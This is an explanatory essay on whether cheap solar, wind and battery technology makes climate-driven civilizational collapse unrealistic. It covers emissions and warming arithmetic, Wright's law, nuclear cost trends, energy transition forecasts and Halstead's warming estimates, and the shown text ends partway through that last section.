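# Does technological progress make climate-driven civilizational collapse unrealistic?

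## What the question asks about emissions, warming and collapse

Climate change today is mostly the result of people burning coal, oil and gas. This releases carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for a very long time and warms the planet by trapping heat near its surface. In 1988, delegates at a conference in Toronto warned that the ultimate consequences could be second only to a global nuclear war. Since then, solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become far cheaper, and in 2026 the scientists who design emissions scenarios for climate models dropped their highest one. Some writers conclude that technology has made a climate-driven collapse of civilization unrealistic. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what they mean by "collapse" and "unrealistic", which people in this debate use in quite different ways.

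### From energy use to social breakdown

When people get energy from fossil fuels, they release carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. Warming causes deadlier heatwaves, failed harvests and flooded coasts, and severe enough damage might break the institutions that keep people fed and at peace. A climate-driven collapse requires every one of these steps, which gives the optimist an advantage, because reliably stopping any one of them would prevent it. The usual reply is that the steps need not all be large, because a fragile society may collapse under fairly modest damage.

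Researchers measure emissions and warming every year, but there is much less evidence about whether warming could lead to collapse. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at the equivalent of 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with about 73% of that from fossil fuels. Clean energy could remove roughly the fossil fuel share. The rest comes mostly from cleared land, farming, cement, waste and industrial gases, which cheap solar power does little to reduce. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an article calling for research on worst cases, points out that few studies have estimated the total damage from warming of 3 °C or more.

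The planet is now about 1.4 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, the usual baseline for the pre-industrial climate. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, and that this warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

November 2026 was 2.05 °C above the 1850–1900 average, the first month on record above 2 °C, according to The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). A strong El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific that releases ocean heat into the air, raised that month's temperature. The temperature goals in the 2015 Paris Agreement, an international treaty to limit warming, refer to averages over decades, so the 1.4 °C figure is the right comparison.

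### Why warming follows the running total

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, unlike smoke, which rain washes out within days or weeks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, found in 2023 that the oceans and land take up about 56% of each year's emissions. The rest stays in the air, where the concentration of carbon dioxide reached 425.6 parts per million in 2025, up 15.6 since 2019.

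Because the gas accumulates, warming tracks cumulative emissions, meaning all the carbon dioxide emitted over time, and depends very little on the year in which any given tonne went up. The relationship is close to a straight line:

added warming in °C ≈ 0.45 × added carbon dioxide in thousands of billions of tonnes

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, where "likely" means at least two chances in three. Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already there absorbs much of the same heat. But as total emissions grow, the oceans become less able to absorb both CO2 and heat, so more of each tonne stays in the air and more of the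 trapped heat stays near the surface.

The formula fits past warming reasonably well. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019 and roughly 250 billion more from 2020 to 2025, for which the formula gives 1.2 °C of warming. The difference between that and the actual 1.37 °C is the net effect of everything else. Methane and other gases warm the planet, while aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from the same fuels as the carbon dioxide, cool it by reflecting sunlight. Closing a coal plant ends its carbon dioxide emissions but also removes some of that cooling, so part of the benefit is delayed.

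The world now emits about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, enough to add nearly 0.02 °C annually. Suppose that emissions fell from there to zero in a straight line. The formula then gives the further warming from carbon dioxide alone:

| Years to reach zero | Further emissions (billion tonnes) | Further warming (likely range) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 525 | 0.24 °C (0.14–0.33) |
| 50 | 1,050 | 0.47 °C (0.28–0.66) |
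| 100 | 2,100 | 0.95 °C (0.57–1.32) |

The speed of emissions cuts matters a great deal, but even fast cuts leave some further warming. A solar farm that replaces a coal plant prevents future CO2 emissions but does not remove the CO2 already in the air. If its electricity only adds to the existing supply, cumulative emissions grow as before. Cheaper clean energy therefore slows warming and can help stop it, but it cannot bring the temperature back down.

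Stopping warming requires net zero, the point at which removals fully balance emissions. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023), a review, describes two opposing effects after net zero. Oceans and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, while the deep ocean draws less and less heat from the surface, which warms the surface. The IPCC's best estimate is that the two effects offset each other and the temperature levels off, give or take 0.3 °C if the world has warmed by about 2 °C.

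Other changes would still continue. The IPCC expects seas to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 2 to 6 metres at 2 °C, though it has low confidence in these figures. In simulations reported by King (2025) in *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes*, many people live in places where the local climate keeps changing detectably after net zero.

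Lowering temperatures would require carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it durably. If the formula also holds in reverse, cooling by 0.1 °C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of current global emissions, on top of the removal needed to balance remaining emissions. The amount needed may be higher, since in some models large amounts of warming do not reverse as neatly as they accumulated.

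Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Sensitivity relates warming to concentration and includes the warming that the slow response of the oceans delays, whereas the warming-per-tonne formula relates warming to emissions, more or less as it happens. Both are uncertain for overlapping reasons, above all the behaviour of clouds. If the true sensitivity is high, the same emissions cause more warming, regardless of progress in solar power.

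### Harm, catastrophe and collapse

People who disagree about "collapse" are often talking about different outcomes. The mildest is large harm, meaning many deaths, heavy economic losses or ruined ecosystems while governments and markets keep working. For example, sustained warming of 2 °C would destroy virtually all warm-water coral reefs, but that would not necessarily cause any government to fall.

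Kemp and colleagues propose defining global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They also set a lower threshold at 10%. With a little over eight billion people alive, these losses would be about two billion and 800 million deaths. Kemp and colleagues admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% because losses on that scale have precedents, and 25% because it would be unprecedented.

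Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of population, political order and economic complexity. It concerns the structure of a society more than its death toll. A famine or a lost war does not qualify if the state and the economy recover within a generation. One country can collapse while its neighbours carry on, but the question here is about civilization as a whole.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Kemp and colleagues do not use the concept because, they argue, nobody can say what humanity's potential is without first settling what people ought to value. It is still useful for naming the worst possible outcomes.

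A reader can accept any of these claims and deny the next. Someone may expect deadlier summers, more expensive food and abandoned coastlines and still doubt that two billion people will die. Mass death does not guarantee collapse either. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but kingdoms, towns and the Church survived. Even a worldwide collapse would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. But climate change could make rebuilding harder, because damage that people could manage in calm times might become dire after a disaster such as a nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues include this among their reasons for concern.

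People debating climate change can easily confuse human extinction, the collapse of states and severe disasters. Evidence that warming will not drive humans extinct does little to show that states will survive, and a long list of terrible floods is weak evidence that they will collapse.

### What "unrealistic" can mean

In its strongest sense, "unrealistic" means physically impossible. That claim is hard to defend for collapse, or even for extreme warming. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that warming well above its very likely range "cannot be ruled out" and is part of any risk assessment.

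More often, "unrealistic" means implausible as a forecast. The decision to drop the highest emissions scenario is a judgment of this kind. An emissions scenario is an internally consistent story about future emissions that scientists feed into climate models, and it has no probability attached. When scenario designers retire one, they are judging that emissions are unlikely to follow that path, not how strongly the climate will respond to the emissions that do occur or how societies will cope. Warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the new, lower high-end scenario, according to the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling.

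"Unrealistic" can also mean too improbable to plan for, which is much harder to establish than it looks. Households insure against fires they do not expect to have. A 1% chance of losing a quarter of humanity amounts, in expectation, to some 20 million deaths. A government would be reckless to ignore that risk, even though a forecaster would be right to leave it out of the central forecast. Whether planners can disregard a risk depends on its probability, the size of the loss and the cost of precautions, so climate science alone cannot settle the matter.

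There is also no reliable estimate of the probability of climate-driven collapse. Kemp and colleagues call this deep uncertainty and argue that it should prompt more precaution. Their argument is fair but needs some limit, because almost any imaginable disaster has an unknown probability, and governments cannot prepare for all of them. The case for preparing is stronger when somebody can describe, step by step, how the disaster would happen.

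Showing that collapse is a bad forecast does not by itself show that it is safe to disregard. Much of the dispute arises because one side shows that collapse is a bad forecast and the other takes this as a claim that the risk can be ignored.

### Two ways for technology to matter

Technology can interrupt the path from emissions to collapse in two places. Mitigation cuts greenhouse gas emissions, which limits the warming that everyone eventually faces, so a tonne that China or Texas avoids helps Bangladesh as much as it helps anyone. Adaptation reduces the harm that a given amount of warming does, through measures such as home cooling, sea walls and heat-tolerant crops. Its benefits mostly stay where somebody has paid for them, which is a problem for the poorest countries.

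Kemp and colleagues break any climate risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Mitigation reduces the hazard, while adaptation reduces exposure and vulnerability. The response is what people do once trouble starts, and it can make things worse, as when governments ban food exports during a shortage and pass the shortage on to their neighbours. Better batteries do little to improve such responses.

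Some technologies both cut emissions and help people cope with warming, such as an air conditioner that runs on cheap solar power. Solar geoengineering doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back to space without removing carbon dioxide from the air.

People who judge these links differently fall into three main camps. Optimists about technology hold that cheap clean energy has made extreme warming implausible, and that societies that keep growing richer and adapting can cope with the warming that remains, so collapse is no longer realistic. Critics reply that the world is replacing fossil fuels too slowly to prevent large harms, whether or not those harms amount to collapse. Kemp and colleagues, along with others who worry about fragile societies, hold that even moderate warming could lead to collapse if one crisis sets off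 others in food, finance and war.

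## Why solar, wind and batteries became cheap, and why nuclear power mostly did not

Optimists about technology argue largely from prices. If clean energy costs less than coal, oil and gas, people will buy it to save money, even where governments do little about the climate. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheaper so steadily that forecasters have had some success extrapolating the trend. Nuclear reactors also generate electricity without burning anything, but in most countries they have become more expensive.

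### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern, which economists call Wright's law or the experience curve:

unit cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and cumulative production is the total number of units made so far. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, which is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

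Solar modules, the finished panels, have had a learning rate of about 20%, so b is about 0.32. Take a panel that costs $100 when the industry has made one gigawatt of panels in total. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of one large nuclear reactor.)

| Doublings | Total made so far (gigawatts) | Cost of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 |
| 1 | 2 | $80 |
| 2 | 4 | $64 |
| 5 | 32 | $33 |
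| 10 | 1,024 | $11 |

Ten doublings of an industry's cumulative output cut the cost by 89%, but they require that output to grow about a thousandfold. A small industry can double its cumulative output every two years, but one that already makes hundreds of gigawatts a year cannot do so for long, and its costs fall more slowly as its growth slows.

Wright's law describes a correlation between cumulative production and cost. Panels get cheaper because a growing industry attracts engineers, research money and bigger factories, and cumulative production is a convenient measure of all that effort. The main rival is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much anyone makes. While production grows exponentially, the two rules give nearly the same forecasts. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way,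 Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that they have been about equally accurate on past data. The difference matters for policy because a government can simply wait for cheap panels if costs fall with time alone, but somebody has to buy expensive panels first if costs fall with production.

### What the price records show

Way and colleagues at Oxford estimate that solar power has become more than a thousand times cheaper since its first commercial use in 1958. The climate economist Wagner writes in *The Climate Tipping Point We Want* that panel prices have fallen by well over 99% since the first rooftop installations of the early 1980s. Module prices have fallen especially fast since 2010, by about 20% a year, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*. That rate compounds to a fall of about 96% over fifteen years.

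These figures fit Wright's law fairly well. Solar output grew by an average of 44% a year over three decades. With b at 0.32, that growth should cut costs by about 11% a year, and Way and colleagues report a long-run decline near 10%.

They put wind power in the same group of steadily improving technologies, although its output has grown more slowly, at 23% a year. Much of wind's progress came from building larger turbines. Doubling the length of the blades quadruples the area they sweep, and a taller tower reaches stronger, steadier wind, so each turbine produces far more electricity for its cost.

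Recent battery prices are the best documented, because the research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed them every year since 2010. McKerracher, its head of clean transport, puts the average price of lithium-ion packs at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025. Way and colleagues report that between 1995 and 2018, production of lithium-ion batteries grew by 30% a year while costs fell by 12% a year, which implies a learning rate of 25 to 30%.

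Coal, oil and gas, by contrast, cost about what they did 140 years ago, after inflation. Drilling and mining have improved greatly, but companies use up the easiest deposits first, so the improvements go into reaching harder ones. Even an improved coal plant still has to buy coal. Sunlight and wind are free, so nearly the whole cost of a solar or wind farm is equipment and financing.

### Why reactors did not follow

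Way and colleagues fitted Wright's law to American data on the lifetime cost of nuclear electricity and found that costs rose about 15% with each doubling of cumulative output. The margin of error is wide, but costs did not fall in any of the other combinations of cost data they tried. By 2018 the world's reactors had generated more than a hundred times as much electricity in total as they had by 1971, so the industry did not lack experience.

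Unit size explains part of the difference. One large reactor has the capacity of two million 500-watt solar panels. A panel factory can try a change, see within weeks whether it works and apply it to the next million panels. A reactor takes many years to build, often on a new site with a new crew and a revised design, so builders learn slowly and cannot always apply the lessons to the next reactor.

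Slow construction also raises costs because the owner pays interest for years before selling any electricity. At 7% interest, a project that spreads its spending evenly over ten years costs about 40% more than its construction bill. Over five years, the added cost is less than 20%.

The nuclear industry and its regulators also learned from experience that they had underestimated some dangers. Safety rules tightened, and lenders who had watched projects overrun asked for higher interest rates. Way and colleagues count this as learning too, because investors and governments came to account for the risks more accurately.

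Way and colleagues note that modularity, the extent to which a technology consists of small repeated units, accounts for only a small part of the differences in learning rates. They are also sceptical of small modular reactors, which developers hope to build in factories, because navies have built small standardised reactors for decades without costs trending downward. That comparison isn't decisive, since navies prioritise performance and secrecy and have never ordered reactors by the thousand.

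South Korea is the best-known exception. It built similar designs one after another with the same firms, and its construction costs fell, according to data that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. Their figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and Way and colleagues cite two critiques arguing that this measure can badly understate a reactor's cost. Leaving out interest matters less in a country that builds quickly. A more serious problem emerged in 2012, when South Korean investigators found forged safety certificates for reactor parts, which raised doubts about how thorough the checks had been.

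China has built dozens of reactors since 2000, usually much faster and more cheaply than Western countries, and has kept their cost roughly level. This exception to rising costs suggests that American institutions caused much of the increase in the United States. But a level cost means a learning rate near zero. To be generous to nuclear power, Way and colleagues assumed in their forecasts that its cost would stay level at $90 per megawatt-hour.

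Nuclear construction is picking up again. Developers began building more than 12 gigawatts of reactors in 2025, according to *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Running at 90% of capacity, those reactors would produce about 95 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a sixth of the growth in solar generation in 2025 (about 600 terawatt-hours).

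### Who bought the expensive panels

Four countries paid for most of solar power's early development. Researchers at Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the space programme became its first serious customer, since satellites needed a light, long-lasting power source at almost any price. After the oil shock of 1973, the federal government paid for research and bought panels in batches, asking for better designs each time. The Reagan administration cut the programme sharply in the 1980s.

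Japan continued the solar research programme it had started in 1974, and its electronics companies found a market for tiny cells in pocket calculators. From 1994 the Japanese government subsidised panels on ordinary roofs, which gave manufacturers a reason to build larger factories.

Germany then created a mass market. A law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for twenty years, at first about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the normal price of electricity. German customers covered the difference through a charge on their bills. Chinese companies, often using imported machinery, built factories to meet German demand, with help from local governments and state banks. When European governments cut their subsidies after 2010, China introduced a guaranteed price of its own and became the largest buyer as well as the largest maker. Wagner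 puts China's share of the world's solar panels at more than 70%.

Wright's law helps to explain why this relay of national funding worked. At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative production requires twice as many panels as the one before, at about four-fifths of the price, so it costs about 60% more in total. Modest American and Japanese budgets could therefore pay for the early doublings. Germany paid far more because the industry was already big by then.

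Most of the benefit of cheap solar went to people who paid nothing towards making it cheap. For example, Pakistan imported more than 50 gigawatts of solar modules over five years, mainly for households and small businesses tired of power cuts and high bills, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in prices the subsidies caused. Solar manufacturers borrowed silicon and machinery from the computer chip industry, which would have improved anyway. Prices can also fall for reasons other than learning. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports that overcapacity and fierce competition among cell makers helped to cut battery prices by 8% in 2025, and companies cannot sell at thin margins forever. Still, hardly anyone would have bought solar electricity at 50 cents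 without a guarantee, so policy caused at least the German boom. Governments also supported nuclear power generously for half a century and got no comparable fall in cost, so subsidies speed up learning only in technologies that can become cheaper as more of them are built.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In the 2010s, climate policy relied on large computer models that combine the economy, the energy system and emissions. Nine modelling teams in one comparison project published 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to 80% over ten years, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

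Way and colleagues explain why so many teams made the same mistake. A model that includes Wright's law and looks for the cheapest path will tend to put everything into solar at once, since early purchases make later ones cheaper. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar could grow and set floors below which its cost could not fall. Both restrictions raise the projected cost of solar, and real costs have already fallen below many of the floors. A 2010 forecast by Charles Ferguson and colleagues, which applied Wright's law without such restrictions, came much closer to the actual cost of solar in 2020 than any of the model projections of the time.

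Forecasts of solar costs were still too high after 2020. In 2018, an American government laboratory projected in its middle case that a solar plant would cost $1,011 per kilowatt in 2045, and other researchers were still using that projection in 2021. By August 2022, the global average was already $857. The comparison is a little unfair because American projects cost more than the world average, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 years.

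Forecasts of solar installations have a similar record. According to TaiyangNews, the IEA had expected additions to average around 540 gigawatts a year through 2035. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and China accounted for close to 370 of them.

Solar forecasts may not always be too low. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for new solar capacity between 2025 and 2030 to about 3,600 gigawatts (*IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, pv magazine USA, 2025). That averages 600 gigawatts a year over six years, which is no growth from the 2025 level. The cut may not repeat the IEA's earlier error, because it was based on policy changes in China and the United States. China makes up about 60% of sales, so the market depends heavily on its decisions.

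For batteries, the best-known forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2020 BloombergNEF expected average pack prices to reach $101 per kilowatt-hour by 2023, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. The 2023 price was $139.

### Way and colleagues' forecast

Way and colleagues wanted a forecast based on the historical record, with realistic error bars. Their method comes from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which builds on *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). It models each year's change in cost as the growth in cumulative production multiplied by the technology's own exponent b, plus a random shock. About a fifth of each shock carries over into the following year. The size of the shocks is estimated from how erratically the technology's cost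 has changed in the past. Because the shocks add up, the range of possible costs widens with every year ahead, and the forecast always includes some chance that costs will rise.

The researchers tested the method by making forecasts from earlier dates, up to twenty years ahead, using only the data available at the time. They made about 6,000 such forecasts for 50 technologies, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted at every distance into the future. This is much stronger evidence than a curve that merely fits the past. However, the test may contain too few technologies that stalled, because people tend to keep long cost records for products that succeeded.

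Way and colleagues then compared three possible futures up to 2070, all supplying the same energy services, with demand growing by 2% a year:

- In the Fast Transition, solar, wind and batteries keep growing for about a decade at rates somewhat below their historical ones, and fossil fuels are almost gone by around 2050.
- In the Slow Transition, growth in clean technology drops immediately and fossil fuels last until around 2070.
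- In No Transition, the energy system stays much as it is for decades.

They use Wright's law to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water), and they model fossil fuel prices as fluctuating around their long-run averages.

The Fast Transition was the cheapest scenario. The saving depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than one today. At 1.4% a year, the fast path saves about $12 trillion in today's money compared with No Transition, and at 5% it saves about $5 trillion. A slower transition saves less because the world pays for fossil fuels for longer and reaches the cheap end of the experience curve later. A further scenario, in which nuclear power was the main replacement for fossil fuels, cost about $25 trillion more than No Transition at the 1.4% rate. These figures exclude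 any benefit from a cooler climate.

The expected saving is modest. In 2050 the fast path would cost an expected $5.9 trillion a year, about 6% less than the $6.3 trillion expected with no transition. Way and colleagues put the chance that the fast path is cheaper at roughly 80%. They also expect that competition could push fossil fuel prices down, which would shrink the saving. Their result is better evidence that a rapid transition is affordable than that it will happen on its own, because their cost forecasts assume that the world builds the equipment. They say that policies to stimulate demand will probably be necessary.

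### How the forecast has held up

From 2020 to 2025, solar electricity grew almost exactly as fast as in Way and colleagues' fast path. That path starts at 833 terawatt-hours in 2020 and grows by 28% a year, which gives about 2,860 terawatt-hours in 2025. The actual figure was about 2,800, more than 8% of the world's electricity.

The next two years look weaker. The IEA expects solar generation to rise by around 600 terawatt-hours in 2026 and by a similar amount in 2027, according to TaiyangNews. These are large increases, but they amount to growth of 21% and then 18%, while the fast path needs more than 25% in both years.

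Wind has already fallen behind the fast path, on which it would generate more than 3,600 terawatt-hours in 2026. The IEA expects solar to overtake wind that year at about 3,400 terawatt-hours, so its forecast for wind must be lower than that. Wind made up only 20% of the 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity added in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

Prices have also been less steady. BloombergNEF expected battery packs to become about 3% cheaper in 2026. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports that the average price instead rose by 5%, from $111 to $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026 dollars, and that the price of grid storage packs rose by 23% to $89. The causes included unexpectedly strong demand for storage, more expensive materials, new Chinese taxes and American tariffs. The only other annual increase since the survey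 began was 7% in 2022. Wagner's remark that the prices of solar, wind and batteries can only decrease over time is therefore wrong for individual years.

His case is stronger over a longer period. Battery packs in 2026 still cost 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), and BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Lithium carbonate, a key raw material, has dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000. A senior executive at Envision, a Chinese energy company, expects this drop alone to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%, according to Lu's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (2026). Way and colleagues' method easily allows for price rises in a few years out of sixteen.

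Trade policy can keep buyers from benefiting from lower costs. The median price of solar modules imported into the United States has risen by more than 40% since the government imposed new tariffs in 2026 (Casey 2026, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*). Across markets outside China, manufacturers tried to raise module prices in the third quarter of 2026 but mostly failed because demand was weak (Shanghai Metals Market 2026, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*). Battery packs now cost $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China.

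### A cheap panel and a reliable power system

Critics of cheap-solar claims are right that the price of a panel leaves out other costs. A power system that relies on sun and wind needs storage for the night, longer transmission lines, spare capacity and some backup for dull, windless weeks. Battery pack prices also leave out costs. Storage packs average $89 per kilowatt-hour, but a complete Tesla Megapack, with its electronics, cooling and software, costs about $278 per kilowatt-hour before installation, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Inverters and grid connections do not become cheaper when battery cells do.

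Complete battery systems have also been getting cheaper. Their prices fell by 37% in Europe and 29% in China in the year before the 2026 increase, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. BloombergNEF expects four-hour systems to cost $41 per kilowatt-hour in China, $101 in Europe and $108 in the United States in 2035. Buyers are responding to the lower prices, and the world added about 110 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025, more than the gas power capacity it has added in any single year.

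How far this answers the objection depends on how often a battery gets used. Suppose a complete system costs $100 per kilowatt-hour and lasts ten years. Leaving out interest, losses and the electricity that charges it, the cost of each megawatt-hour it delivers is:

| Full uses per year | Example | Cost per megawatt-hour delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Storing midday sun for the evening | $29 |
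| 200 | A storage plant that often sits idle | $50 |
| 10 | Covering a few cloudy spells | $1,000 |
| 1 | Covering one windless fortnight each winter | $10,000 |

Batteries therefore work well for storing solar power overnight but are impractical for storing it until winter. Lu reports that many storage projects in China struggle to earn a return even on very cheap equipment, because plants in most regions charge and discharge only 150 to 250 times a year, compared with about 350 in the better regions.

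Way and colleagues included reliability in their costs. In their Fast Transition scenario, grid batteries hold 20% of an average day's solar and wind generation, and other batteries store a further 10%. To cover long gaps in supply, power companies use spare solar and wind electricity to make hydrogen or fuels such as ammonia, and store enough to back up the grid for a month each year. Annual grid spending in 2050 is $670 billion, compared with $530 billion with no transition, but the Fast Transition is still cheaper overall.

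The weak point in that plan is the stored fuel. Electrolysers have a short and erratic price history, and Way and colleagues' forecasts for them were less accurate than those for solar, wind or batteries. If electrolysers remain too expensive, a country could keep its gas plants for the few weeks a year when other sources can't meet demand. Way and colleagues accept that gas might be cheaper in some places. A grid that ran on gas for two or three weeks a year would cut most of its emissions, but it would still emit some carbon dioxide every winter, which other measures would have to remove for warming to stop.

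## The case that collapse has become unrealistic

Falling prices do not by themselves show that civilization is safe from climate change. To reach that conclusion, optimists need four premises:

1. Clean technology lowers emissions, or at least keeps them well below the worst cases.
2. Lower emissions make extreme warming improbable.
3. Moderate warming, roughly two to four degrees, harms societies but does not destroy them.
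4. Societies that are richer and better equipped than today's can cope with that harm.

If all four are true, climate-driven collapse is unlikely, and possibly too unlikely to plan for. But cheap clean energy is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

| Premise | What clean energy contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions fall | Most of the case | Governments keep supporting the switch, including in industries with no cheap substitute |
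| Extreme warming is improbable | Less carbon dioxide in the air | The climate is not unusually sensitive |
| Moderate warming does not destroy | Almost nothing | Crops, ice sheets and states withstand the heat |
| Richer societies cope | Cheap power for cooling and pumping | Poor countries grow, and their governments work |

A small calculation shows why this matters:

P(collapse) = P(extreme warming) × P(collapse if extreme) + P(moderate warming) × P(collapse if moderate)

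In an example with invented numbers, collapse has a 10% chance if warming passes 4 °C and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If the chance of passing 4 °C is 50%, the total chance of collapse is 5.5%. If technological progress cuts the chance of passing 4 °C to 5%, the total falls to about 1.5%. About two-thirds of that remaining risk comes from moderate warming, so the case that collapse is unrealistic depends on harvests, governments and economic growth as well as on solar prices.

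### Halstead's estimates of emissions and warming

John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) gives the fullest version of the argument. Halstead wrote this book-length report as research for *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. Longtermism is the idea that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority, so Halstead cares most about lasting damage, such as extinction, permanent collapse or prolonged stagnation. Nineteen experts commented on the report, but the conclusions are his own.

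Halstead argues that technology and policy together have made the worst emissions path very unlikely, but he does not expect solar panels alone to displace fossil fuels. In the full text, on the *What We Owe the Future* website, he notes that electricity accounts for only about 40% of emissions from fossil fuels and industry, and that planes, ships, steel and cement are much harder to electrify than cars. He also cites a 2021 study by Aleh Cherp and colleagues, which found that growth in wind and solar was speeding up in only five of the 27 countries it examined.

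That path is RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario of the 2010s. Halstead puts its odds closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, partly because its assumptions are hard to reconcile. To reproduce it with newer models, researchers had to assume that average income reaches $140,000 by 2100 while people burn vastly more coal and clean energy hardly improves. People that rich would almost certainly have better clean technology and be more willing to pay for it. Scenario designers have since dropped the path, which supports this part of the case.

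Halstead estimates that current policies will most likely lead to about 2.7 °C of warming by 2100, with about a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C. He writes that current policy once seemed to imply about 4 °C, with more than a 10% chance of 6 °C.

One of Halstead's main sources is a statistical forecast by Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery (2021). They projected each country's population, income per person and emissions per dollar from past trends with random variation, multiplied the three to get emissions, and fed the results into climate models. Their median warming was 2.8 °C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C. Raftery's 2017 version, which used older data, had a median 0.4 °C higher and an upper end 1 °C higher. The drop is good news, but it also shows how much a careful forecast can change in four years. Halstead concludes that the 2017 estimate was unreliable.

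Part of the improvement comes from better estimates rather than technology. Halstead credits climate scientists with narrowing the range of climate sensitivity, which made very high warming less likely at any given level of emissions.

Geology also limits how much fossil carbon people can burn. Halstead puts the recoverable total at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, though some researchers have assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes remain in fossil fuels, mostly as coal. Much of that coal lies in thin seams more than a kilometre down, and mining companies could reach a large share of it only by setting fire to the seams underground and collecting the gas. Engineers have tried this for over a century without making it commercial, and a Spanish pilot project in 1997 ended in an explosion.

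That limit is not very reassuring. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would emit 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, since each tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of the gas. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, this would add about 5 °C to the existing 1.4 °C. Halstead's estimate for burning everything is 7 °C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. The simple formula is less reliable for totals this large, but the two estimates are close enough to conclude that there is enough fuel for catastrophic warming. Whether people burn it depends on policy and on the price of the alternatives. Halstead thinks they would burn it all only if coal extraction improved greatly while clean technology, which already has strong support, nearly stopped improving.

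### Why Halstead expects societies to survive

Halstead argues that hot or rapidly warming periods have not brought ecological disaster since the Cretaceous period began 145 million years ago. A runaway greenhouse, in which warming causes further warming until the planet becomes uninhabitable, would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about seven times today's level and more than recoverable fossil fuels could produce.

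The survival of species through past hot periods is decent evidence against human extinction. It is much weaker evidence against collapse, because fossils show whether species survived, and humans could survive a hot period that bankrupted every government. Most past warming was also far slower than today's.

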